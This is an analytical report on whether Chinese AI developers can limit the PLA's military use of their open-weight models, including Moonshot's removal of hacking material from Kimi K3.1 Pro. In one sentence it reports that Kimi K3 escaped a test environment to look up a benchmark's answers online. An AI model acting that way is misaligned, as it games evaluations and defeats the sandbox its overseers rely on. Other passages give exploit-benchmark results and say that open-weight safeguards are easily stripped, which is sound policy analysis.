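Only MiniMax had a ban on military use, in the licence for M2.7. Unusually, it would have known of the planned use in advance, because the unit had publicly named MiniMax's models. It could have warned likely bidders that the licence barred military use of M2.7. But a cautious bidder could then have installed the older M2.5, which has no such ban, or proposed only the other three model families. MiniMax could not have sued at that stage, because nobody had yet used the model.

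Restricting access would have come too late for weights that were already public, but it does seem to have shaped the unit's list. The unit asked for four model families with open weights and left out ByteDance's closed Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese models, probably because a hosted model cannot run on an isolated network. The same condition ruled out Qwen 3 Max. Closing a model therefore keeps it out of a project like this one, unless the developer agrees to install a private copy, but the unit can still use whichever models remain open.

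A contractor might still use a developer's hosted service before delivery, for instance to compare models or produce practice material for training. The developer could close the account if it knew the work's purpose, but the contractor would have no reason to disclose that and could do the same work a little more slowly on its own copy of the model.

The developers also could not have trained out the abilities the unit wanted. It wanted to write software and build agents, which are among the main things commercial customers want from the same models. Leaving out hacking material, as Moonshot did five months later for Kimi K3.1 Pro, might have made the unit's tools worse at breaking into other people's systems, but the unit could still have written its own logistics software or an agent that sorts reports.

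The developers could hardly have delayed the installation by refusing to help, because free software for running open models works with all four families. Getting the models to run fast on Huawei's chips is harder, and the developers may unintentionally help the army do it. McFaul and Bresnick report that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips to run their models. If they publish the work they do on this for civilian customers, an army contractor can use it too.

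Naming four model families also protected the unit if any one developer stopped publishing weights. If Moonshot had stopped in June, the project would have lost future Kimi models but kept the old ones and everything from the other three developers. The unit would have been left with ageing software only if all four, and Zhipu, which also had open models, had stopped at about the same time. Chinese developers compete fiercely for users, so each would gain by staying open if the others stopped.

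Acting together, the developers could therefore have changed which MiniMax version the unit got. By sacrificing much more, they could also have slowed its access to later models.

### Whether DeepSeek "willingly provided" support

A US State Department spokesperson, however, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided, and will likely continue to provide, support" to China's military and intelligence operations. The Taipei Times article that carried the statement included no evidence for it.

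The claim that DeepSeek supports the PLA is clearly true if "support" includes publishing a model that the PLA is allowed to use. DeepSeek removed its ban on military use, and journalists have since asked the company about such use, so it almost certainly knows about it. But in this sense Alibaba also supports the PLA, as does any company, Chinese or American, that releases a good model without restrictions, so it would be odd to single out DeepSeek for this reason.

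The spokesperson presumably meant more active support by DeepSeek, such as signing contracts with military bodies, sending engineers to help them, giving them models before release or passing on its users' data. The published studies describe none of these. In Cheung and Lau's account, the firms that win contracts are integrators, and Haver relies on a contractor's statements. The House committees' purchasing records list DeepSeek as a product that the PLA specified. The committees did report signs of direct contact between Zhipu, another developer, and a PLA cyber unit, but they had only "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's offices showed a channel between the two.

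The State Department may know more than it can publish, and the House report has a classified annex. Intelligence agencies could well learn of an arrangement that does not appear on procurement websites. Someone without access to that material can reasonably think the claim plausible, given the pressure the Chinese state can put on a company. But active help to the army remains unproved. This matters because a firm that gives such help is not trying to restrain military use, whereas a firm might be unable to restrain an army that downloads its model.

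DeepSeek was not the only company to stay silent. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about military use of Qwen, nor did Norinco or the universities and defence firms behind the patents, and 100 Trust did not answer questions about its relationship with the PLA. Such widespread silence reveals little about any one company, because a Chinese company would annoy its own government by publicly distancing itself from the army and invite American sanctions by confirming a relationship.

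### Doubts inside the PLA

Some of the strongest limits on military use have come from the PLA's own researchers, who worry that the models are unreliable. Several of their warnings predate R1. Haver reports that in February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, wrote that the limitations of systems like ChatGPT could have catastrophic consequences if the army connected them to command and control. That June, researchers at the academy and two civilian universities found that language models made things up too often for direct use in analysing public information. This second group were enthusiasts who had built such a model themselves.

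Cheung and Lau describe later PLA tests in which DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The PLA researchers recommended V3 for small autonomous platforms because it was more compact than R1. The full versions of the two models have the same number of parameters, so the researchers may have been comparing smaller variants or may have been wrong. The mistake or loose wording is a reminder that PLA researchers can know less about these models than their developers do.

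The isolation from the internet that keeps developers out also makes their models less useful to the army. An August 2024 article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, compared large models to encyclopedias that can draw only on their training data, and argued that they need fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield. A hosted chatbot can search the web for current events, but a model on a closed network has no information from after its training ended unless the unit supplies it. The army therefore needs a steady flow of current, well-organised data before the model is much use for intelligence.

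Secrecy also makes it harder for the PLA to use AI models. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information and trained a domestic one to run entirely within military networks, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). In a November 2023 article that Haver summarises, Academy of Military Science researchers complained that they had too little of the specialist data needed for specialist models, partly because state secrets are difficult to use for training.

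Other PLA analysts object to the models' openness, fearing that an enemy could study a public model for weaknesses, manipulate it or use it to extract data. An adversary can download DeepSeek's weights as easily as the PLA can and look for inputs that make the model fail. Supporters of wide deployment propose verification, watermarks and stronger log-in checks. These would help show who had used or altered a copy, but anyone could still study the original.

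Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* describes an article in which researchers from the Joint Staff of the commission that commands the PLA wrote of a "trust crisis" because officers cannot see how AI reaches its decisions. The researchers also asked whether the operator, the developer or the state should answer for war crimes that involve an AI system. If Chinese law ever gave developers part of that responsibility, they would have a strong reason to care who used their models. Colville cautions that the PLA may have allowed the article to be published as a signal or as misdirection.

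The enthusiasts' evidence deserves as much suspicion as the sceptics'. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University announced that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is hardly enough time to read one, let alone plan for it. The system was probably doing something closer to scoring variations on a formula than to military planning. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, among others, have praised DeepSeek for needing less energy and computing power than its American rivals. One paper put its size at an eighth of GPT-4's, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

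These doubts probably restrain the PLA most where a mistake could kill someone or mislead a commander. They matter much less for translation, drafting and software, where a person can check the result, and developers could not train those uses out of their models anyway. The doubts will also weaken as the models improve. The tests that Cheung and Lau cite date from 2025, and DeepSeek has since released V4. Banks and hospitals also want models that give steady answers, run quickly on Chinese chips and invent fewer facts, and developers cannot make those improvements for them without also making them for the army.

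## Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that cannot improve an open model for civilians alone can still leave out an ability for all users. Moonshot tried this by training Kimi K3.1 Pro without material on cyberattacks. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 and, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, released the weights on 4 November.

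### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier model, K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the model's gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Moonshot trained it on hundreds of kinds of work at once.

As the training grew, the model also got better at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to computer security material in two stages of training. Some was in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first long pass over text and the final practice on tasks, and some was in the practice tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming work.

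Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is generous, because Moonshot presumably chose the practice tasks, and they included vulnerability research, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version with the security material left in and ran both on its own test, xdev-bench-hard. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

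| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material left in | 90.5% |

The new training raised the unfiltered version 57 points above K3 and the published version 48 points, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. The rest came either from security material that the filter missed or from ordinary training in programming. It was probably mostly the latter, since a model that can follow a large program well enough to repair it can also find where it breaks. If so, the filter will matter less with each new version as Moonshot keeps improving Kimi's programming.

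The 9.5-point drop matters more in attacks with several stages, because the published model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one and failures add up across stages. If an attack needed five exploits in a row, and the model had the benchmark's chance of success at each, the unfiltered version would complete it 61 per cent of the time and the published one 35 per cent. The removal would hinder attackers much less if they could retry or move on to an easier target.

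They could also switch to another model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is free to download and beats the published Kimi on Moonshot's own test, so Moonshot denied such users only about five points on that test, from 85.7 to 90.5. Tests by the firm Vals, described in The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, also suggest that open models are strong at this work. On two simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, against 81 per cent for Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners.

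### A limit in the weights and a limit in the licence

Unlike MiniMax's ban on military use, Moonshot's limit is built into every copy of the weights. Even if a contractor renames K3.1 Pro and installs it on an isolated network, the model is worse at writing exploits than if Moonshot had not removed the hacking material.

But a filter weakens the model's hacking ability for every user and purpose, including a hospital checking its own software. A contract term of the kind Anthropic has insisted on with the Pentagon restricts particular uses without changing the model's abilities. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. This may be one reason it removed only part of the ability.

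Moonshot filtered the training data but did not also ban military use in the licence. According to Metro Libre, K3.1 Pro's licence sets two conditions, both commercial, like K3's. The K3 licence exempts "internal use" from its conditions, meaning any use that does not make the model or its outputs available to third parties. A PLA unit that ran K3 on its own network for its own staff would fit that description well.

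### How long the limit lasts

Refusals are easy to remove from an open model, and in K3 they hardly worked to begin with. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, though it wasn't very good at either. On average it got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent for K3 in the same assessment, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. K3's lack of skill had limited misuse more than its refusals had, and the further training removed most of that protection.

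*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and other institutions, is the best-known evidence that leaving material out of the training data protects a model for longer than safeguards added after training. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, roughly the contents of two thousand long books. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models protected only after training, and they did as well as unfiltered models in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance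 through a search tool.

These results probably make Moonshot's filter look more durable than it is. The researchers filtered the data before their models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot began with K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. The subjects also differ. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specific facts that rarely appear elsewhere and that a model cannot easily work out without having seen them. Much of exploit writing is programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept, and material about software flaws is public and plentiful. K3.1 Pro is also about 400 times the size of the models in the study, and large models tend to learn from fewer examples, though training on each example takes more compute.

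Moonshot's comparison shows what filtering had removed at release, but not how much of it further training would restore. OpenAI tested the effect of further training before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained them to be as good at hacking and biology as it could, and found that they still fell short of o3, a closed model it was already selling. A similar test of K3.1 Pro would show whether a determined user could recover the missing 9.5 points in a weekend or would need several months.

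For many military users, the size of K3.1 Pro is a greater obstacle than the filter. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 could not have loaded the model on them. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Further training takes even more memory. A national institute with a large computing centre could do it, but a regional unit would probably choose a smaller model from another developer, which may have had no filter.

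### Abilities that a developer cannot filter out

The only known PLA notice that names Kimi, from May 2026, was for writing software and building agents, the skills that Moonshot worked hardest to improve. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models do programming tasks from the command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. An army that adopts the new Kimi therefore gets a model that is nearly the best available at programming, though weaker at hacking.

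The requests for cyber ranges named DeepSeek. If they had named Kimi, the filter would have mattered a little, but an instructor could still test most trainees with a model that solves 81 per cent of hard exploit tasks. The model would also be useful for the rest of the work on a range, such as inventing scenarios, playing the defender and marking results.

No developer could filter out translation, because a model learns it from nearly all the text it sees in more than one language, and the same applies to summarising. Planning is even harder to isolate, because a model learns it from every task with several steps. Moonshot could not remove the model's ability to schedule a supply convoy without also removing its ability to organise a software project, because both depend on the same skill.

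Hacking is easier to isolate. Moonshot could identify and remove the security material, and Kimi K3.1 Pro remained an excellent programmer. But the model regained most of its hacking ability through its programming ability.

Some purely military material, such as tactical manuals, weapons handbooks and aerial photographs labelled with types of tank, would be easy to find and of little use to civilians. A developer could filter it all out, but the army owns better versions and can train the model on them. The filter might still slow down units short of specialist data.

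### Whom Moonshot had in mind

Moonshot's explanation does not mention armies. In The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that, as a working rule, K3.1 Pro should remain behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also wants such abilities to spread gradually.

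This rule compares models without regard to who uses them. It also allows more hacking ability every year, because closed models keep improving and open models are allowed to follow three months behind. A company trying to keep the military from using its model would be unlikely to choose a rule that gives the army the same hacking ability three months later. The rule makes much more sense as a defense against criminals and amateurs, because the delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the closed models first.

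Foreign criticism may also have influenced the decision. Constantin recalls that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore had good reason to show Washington some restraint, but there is no direct evidence that this was its motive. The filter would have been a sensible precaution even without American pressure.

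Beijing had similar worries. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and to require licences for exporting AI tools that help find software flaws. A week is too short to train two versions of a model this large, so Moonshot must have decided on the filter before the proposal was public, though it may have heard about it in advance. A ministry spokesperson warns in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and names "non-state actors or malicious entities" as the danger. On this view, limits on hacking protect the Chinese military, among others.

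Moonshot's filter therefore suits the state. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft rules would require an export licence for the weights of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, a threshold that K3 and K3.1 Pro both exceed. The ministry promises quick, automatic licences for open-source releases. A developer that has already cut its model's hacking skills will find it easier to keep getting them. A ban on military use would not win Moonshot the same favour with the ministry and might offend the army.

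### A version without the limit

Moonshot could give the Chinese state a version without the limit. It has already trained one with the security material left in, which scored 90.5 per cent in Moonshot's comparison. If Moonshot still has the file, it could supply a copy. If it has deleted the file, it could train another, because it knows which data it took out.

The draft export rules would not prevent Moonshot from giving a stronger version of the model to an institute in Beijing, because the transfer would take place within China. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explained in November 2026, when the rules were still a draft, that they deal with the transfer of technology out of China.

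It is not publicly known whether Moonshot kept the unfiltered model, whether any Chinese agency has asked for it, or how Moonshot would respond to such a request. There is no sign in reports of the release that the company handed the model over. The PLA may have little use for it, since DeepSeek's model scores within five points of it on the same test and the PLA has its own hackers and training data.

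The filter affects a PLA unit that relies on an integrator and the public weights, because the unit gets the same weaker Kimi as everyone else. To get the stronger version, someone in the state would have to approach Moonshot, which would then have to agree or refuse.

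## Alleged military ties of Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu

A developer can refuse the military only when the two deal directly. American officials or journalists have alleged some kind of dealings between the military and Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu. All three companies have objected, but they deny different things. Two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, so the military may already have approached the company.

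### Zhipu and the Entity List

Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu in 2019. According to OODAloop's summary of a Financial Times article, Zhipu built chatbots with local governments to answer residents' questions about rubbish collection and parking.

On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries to the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. As a result, American suppliers need a licence to send Zhipu goods or technology, and the government generally denies these licences, according to Malay Mail (2025).

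The department did not accuse Zhipu of selling anything to the PLA, and it named no contract, customer or weapon. The reason it gave could cover a secret project for the army or a published paper that military engineers found useful. Officials do not need proof of a sale to list a company. They need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security interests or poses a significant risk of doing so, and they do not have to publish those facts. They add a company by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The listing shows that officials had evidence they found persuasive, but outsiders cannot assess that evidence.

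Zhipu immediately issued a statement, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, saying that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. The company did not deny having military customers or say that it would turn them away.

Zhipu was right about its business, or at least about its ability to raise money. It raised about HK$4.3 billion by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and then sold new shares for HK$31.41 billion (US$4 billion), according to Conventus Law. By June it was planning a second listing in Shanghai and a new English name, Z.AI, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board*. Losing American chips also mattered less than it might have, because earlier export controls had already cut Zhipu off from the best ones, as TechCentral (2025) pointed out. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes GLM-5,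 which Zhipu released in February 2026, as compatible with Huawei's chips and only just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding tests.

### Zhipu's listing documents

Zhipu, then formally called Knowledge Atlas Technology in English, announced in December 2025 that it would exclude American investors from its share offering. It cited the American rule on outbound investment, which took effect in January 2025. The rule restricts investment in Chinese AI for military and intelligence purposes, but also in civilian models trained with enough computing power, so the exclusion is not an admission of military work.

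Zhipu's prospectus groups its customers into businesses, public-sector bodies and individuals, so a military hospital or research institute could be counted as a public-sector body without being identified as military. The five largest customers accounted for 40 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025. Companies that list in Hong Kong commonly leave such customers unnamed, and the prospectus does not show whether the PLA is among Zhipu's.

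According to the prospectus, Zhipu offers an online service and also installs models on the machines of organisations whose data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. It will adapt a model to the customer's data. PLA units usually get this kind of service from an integrator. When Zhipu provides it directly, the company signs the contract and knows who the customer is, so it could refuse a military buyer or ban military use in the contract. When a PLA unit asked in October 2024 for GLM on an office network, Zhipu could have been the supplier, but so could any integrator with a copy of the open weights.

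### The visits to Zhipu's headquarters

IANS reports that the visitors were associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the branch whose procurement department banned 100 Trust. The committees believe the bureau handles signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The latest visit was in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

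American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement based on credible and plausible information that is not corroborated well enough for higher confidence. Here it applies to the inference that there was a channel. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee reported the visits without that qualification. They had classified briefings, so they may know more about the purpose of the visits than they published. The public version covers the subject in an annex of less than a page.

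If the visits took place as described, the bureau may have wanted to buy something from Zhipu, to recruit, or to warn the company about foreign spies, since a leading AI company on an American sanctions list is an obvious target. It may also have asked for help and been refused, although several visits fit a continuing relationship better than a single refusal.

A cyber unit would have good reason to be interested in Zhipu's models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight GLM could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called the GLM model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber work. But the bureau could download a public model without visiting Zhipu. If it came to Zhipu about the company's models, it probably wanted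 something that only Zhipu could provide or refuse, such as engineers' time, early access to the next version or a copy without safeguards.

According to Markus Seyfferth (2026), who summarised Bloomberg's reporting in the German online magazine Dr. Web, four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI project whose funders included an institute that MI5, the British security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. Such a tie would make the founders unlikely to be surprised if the 1st Bureau approached them, but it is not evidence that the company sold anything to the army.

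### Alibaba and the White House memo

The allegation against Alibaba is more serious. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo alleging that the company gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) quotes the memo's main charge, that Alibaba gives the Chinese government and the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, along with "different AI-related services".

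If the charge is true, Alibaba is a direct supplier, because nobody can download its payment records or its large cloud business. The mention of AI services matters for the same reason, since a PLA unit that rented AI from Alibaba's cloud would depend on the company every day.

The published evidence is thin. TRT World reported that the memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, but that the Financial Times did not print that material and could not verify the claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reports that the memo also gave no details of what the PLA was supposedly targeting. The White House's claim that the intelligence supports the charge carries some weight, since agencies rarely declassify such material without reason, but the published evidence does not show whether the alleged ties involved a signed contract, a compelled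 handover, or a military unit opening an ordinary account.

Alibaba called the claims "complete nonsense". It also described the leak as a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). That motive is possible, because Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce only two weeks earlier, but the leaked document could still be genuine.

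China's foreign ministry also issued a denial. As summarized in MLex's *China denies report alleging Alibaba aided military data collection* (2025), the ministry denied asking Alibaba to help with unlawful data collection or storage. The word "unlawful" narrows the denial considerably, since Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, based his case on that obligation in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2025). He argued that Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over sensitive data and software flaws, or it would suffer as its founder Jack Ma had. Ma largely disappeared from public view after criticising China's financial regulators in 2020. His case shows that Beijing can humble a very powerful businessman, but the dispute was about finance, not military data. If Moolenaar is right, Alibaba's willingness to comply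 hardly matters, but his argument would apply equally to every large company in China, so it cannot show that Alibaba in particular did what the memo alleged.

### Alibaba and the Section 1260H list

The Pentagon publishes its own list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, under Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. Its effects are milder than those of the Entity List, and a listing does not itself ban exports or investment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a listing is a warning to exporters that the company may be a military end user, and it brings closer scrutiny of federally funded research proposals. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has also been barred from contracting with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy other suppliers' goods if they contain listed companies' products.

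The legal definition of a "Chinese military company" covers companies that the PLA owns or controls. It also covers "military-civil fusion contributors", which can qualify through research projects with China's industry ministry or by having premises in certain industrial zones. A company can therefore meet the definition without selling anything to the PLA. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of these companies in January 2025, and the drone maker DJI has challenged its listing in court.

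In October 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, told leaders in Congress that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new edition that named both, then withdrew it the same day without giving a reason. Alibaba responded that it was not a military company, took no part in military-civil fusion and would take legal action against attempts to misrepresent it.

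The withdrawal left Alibaba off the list but did not clear it of the alleged military ties. Officials may have changed their minds about the evidence, or decided that the announcement would upset trade talks with Beijing. In June 2026, CNAS wrote that the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024. That overlooks Zhipu's listing, and also Tencent's if the Pentagon's list counts as a sanction, but it suggests that Alibaba was still unlisted at that time. The law requires a new list every year until 2030, so Alibaba could still be added.

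### Baidu and the Ernie experiment

The allegations against Baidu began with an academic paper. On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a laboratory at the PLA's Information Engineering University had tested a military AI system on two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. The system turned battlefield information into text or images, passed them to a chatbot and generated its own follow-up questions. The researchers hoped the system would learn from the answers how human opponents behave.

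Baidu said it had no business collaboration with the paper's authors or their university and had provided them with no tailored service. It said that if they had used Ernie, they had used the version open to the public. Its shares still fell by more than 11 per cent in Hong Kong on 15 January, the next trading day.

Baidu's explanation fits what the newspaper described. The researchers sent the chatbot questions and collected its answers, which required only an account. Alibaba, a direct competitor of Baidu's, owns the newspaper, but the research paper existed and Baidu did not dispute that.

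Baidu's denial of a partnership does not rule out that the laboratory used Ernie. The model then ran on Baidu's servers, so the laboratory's questions would have passed through them, and Chinese rules tie online accounts to a real identity, usually through a phone number. Baidu could have searched its records for the questions quoted in the paper, closed the accounts and barred military institutions from the service. It announced none of these steps in its statement. It may have searched without saying so, or seen no reason to search because the researchers were using the service as any customer could.

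That opportunity has since shrunk, because in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A laboratory that repeated the experiment on a downloaded copy would leave no trace on Baidu's servers, so Baidu could repeat its denial with more confidence.

### What a company gains by denying

Baidu was worth around US$40 billion before the report, so the fall wiped out more than US$4 billion of its value in a day. Alibaba's American shares fell by about 4 per cent when news of the White House memo broke, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. For a company of its size, that was a loss of more than US$10 billion. Share prices can recover, and the losses fall on shareholders rather than on the company's cash flow. But they are far larger than PLA contracts for AI. Even 100 Trust,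 one of the big winners, gets contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Baidu would have needed several hundred contracts of 50 million yuan each to bring in US$4 billion in revenue, and its profit would have been smaller.

A large company with foreign shareholders therefore stands to lose more than it gains from open military work. This also makes its denials weak evidence, because a company that did supply the army would have just as much reason to deny it. A denial is stronger evidence the more specific it is. Baidu denied a specific relationship, and a single contract could prove that denial false. Zhipu's complaint about the "factual basis" of a decision would be much harder to disprove.

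Domestic incentives, by contrast, discourage Chinese developers from refusing military work. The House committees report that China's leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu's loss in 2024 was more than nine times its revenue. It will need backers for years, and some of them answer to the Communist Party, which also controls the army. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) said Zhipu's closeness to the government brings it business in China but suspicion abroad. Nobody has shown that Zhipu would lose a subsidy or a government customer if it turned the PLA away, but its managers would be unwise to ignore the possibility.

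American sanctions may also deter less once they are in place. Before January 2025, Zhipu could avoid the Entity List by not working with the army. Now that it is on the list, refusing military work would gain it little in Washington unless officials believed the refusal and voted unanimously to remove it. Investors in Hong Kong have bought its shares despite the sanctions. Zhipu still has some reason for restraint, because further measures could frighten off the foreign customers it wants. But Alibaba and Baidu have much more reason to avoid military work, because they have more foreign investors and had stayed off the Pentagon's list at least until the middle of 2026.

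A developer can avoid most of this dilemma by publishing its model's weights, which lets the army use a capable model without a contract. Haver (2025), in a study for Recorded Future, judged it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry had built intelligence tools on models from Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. Both companies could accept that finding and still truthfully say that they had signed no military contracts. Publishing the weights also benefits the state by spreading Chinese technology abroad.

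The developers may not have planned this arrangement. Open weights attract programmers and foreign users, and American companies publish them too. But because the arrangement means a company seldom has to deal with military customers, it has less reason to adopt a policy on them. If it does refuse one, it can hardly announce the refusal without annoying its own government.

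## Two Chinese firms that declared limits on military use

No leading Chinese maker of language models is known to have publicly turned the PLA away. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 comes closest, but there are no reports of the company enforcing it against a military. Two Chinese hardware companies, DJI and Unitree, have taken clearer positions. DJI, in Shenzhen, dominates the world market for small drones, and Unitree, in Hangzhou, is one of the biggest makers of robot dogs. Both have declared that they oppose arming their products, but soldiers have armed them anyway.

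A drone is only an analogy for a language model. DJI has to build and ship each drone, and an army that loses drones has to buy more. DJI and Unitree should therefore have more chances to restrain a military user than a developer has after publishing its model's weights. Whatever kept the two firms from restraining military users would probably stop the developer too.

### DJI's rules for its dealers

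DJI sells through distributors and resellers, and much of its policy concerns them. In a statement updated in April 2022, DJI said that it did not sell its drones for military use, adapt them for armies, or service any that it knew to be in military use, and that it opposed attaching weapons to its drones. Its dealers had agreed not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" to use the drones for military purposes, and DJI would drop any dealer that could not comply.

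These rules stop only buyers who make their military purpose obvious. As DJI describes them, a dealer may not sell to someone who is plainly buying for an army, but it does not have to ask. A volunteer who wants ten drones for the front can buy them by not mentioning what they are for.

DJI has also varied what it forbids. In November 2022, a month after the Pentagon put it on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, DJI referred to combat rather than military use, wording that would let a dealer supply an army with drones for mapping or training. In August 2023 the state-run Global Times reported that the company opposed "military or war purposes". In a June 2024 letter to the US House of Representatives, published in sUAS News' *DJI writes to the house* (2024), DJI again referred to combat, this time "in China or otherwise". That phrase covers the PLA, but there is no public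 record of DJI refusing the PLA anything.

Declarations of this kind cost little to make. iFlight, another drone maker, has published DJI's four points almost word for word.

### The suspension of sales in Russia and Ukraine

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, DJI temporarily suspended all business in both countries. In its notice, the company mentioned only a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions". But DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg said in a statement quoted in Fortune (Gordon, 2022) that the company wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat.

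The decision was risky. Jiang reports in *Chinese drone maker DJI suspends operations in Russia, Ukraine* that few Chinese technology companies had publicly suspended business with Russia, partly because Beijing opposes sanctions against Moscow. DJI reduced the risk by suspending operations in Russia and Ukraine at the same time, which let Lisberg say that the company was making no statement about either country.

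DJI also offered to block all of its drones from Ukraine with geofencing, the software that keeps them out of restricted areas, according to NextShark's *Drone maker DJI becomes first Chinese company to openly halt business*. Like Moonshot's filter on hacking material, a geofence is part of the product and applies equally to every user. It would have grounded Ukraine's own DJI drones along with Russia's. It might also have missed some drones, because they can fly without ever going online to receive the new boundary.

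The Russian and Ukrainian armies went on using DJI's drones. In August 2022 Russia's embassy in China praised the company's Mavic as "a true symbol of modern warfare", and DJI rejected the praise. That November, DJI conceded that it could not influence the use of its drones "once they leave our control". In a later American court case, it acknowledged that armies used its technology in conflicts, and the evidence included drones that Russian and Ukrainian forces had modified to carry small explosives.

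Resale explains much of this. DJI's withdrawal ended only official sales, and a buyer in a third country can still purchase drones from an honest dealer and carry them over a border. DJI faced the same problem in Sudan. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DJI responded*, the company answers a Human Rights Watch report by saying that it has no authorised resellers in the country. If the drones there were genuine, somebody must have brought them in from elsewhere.

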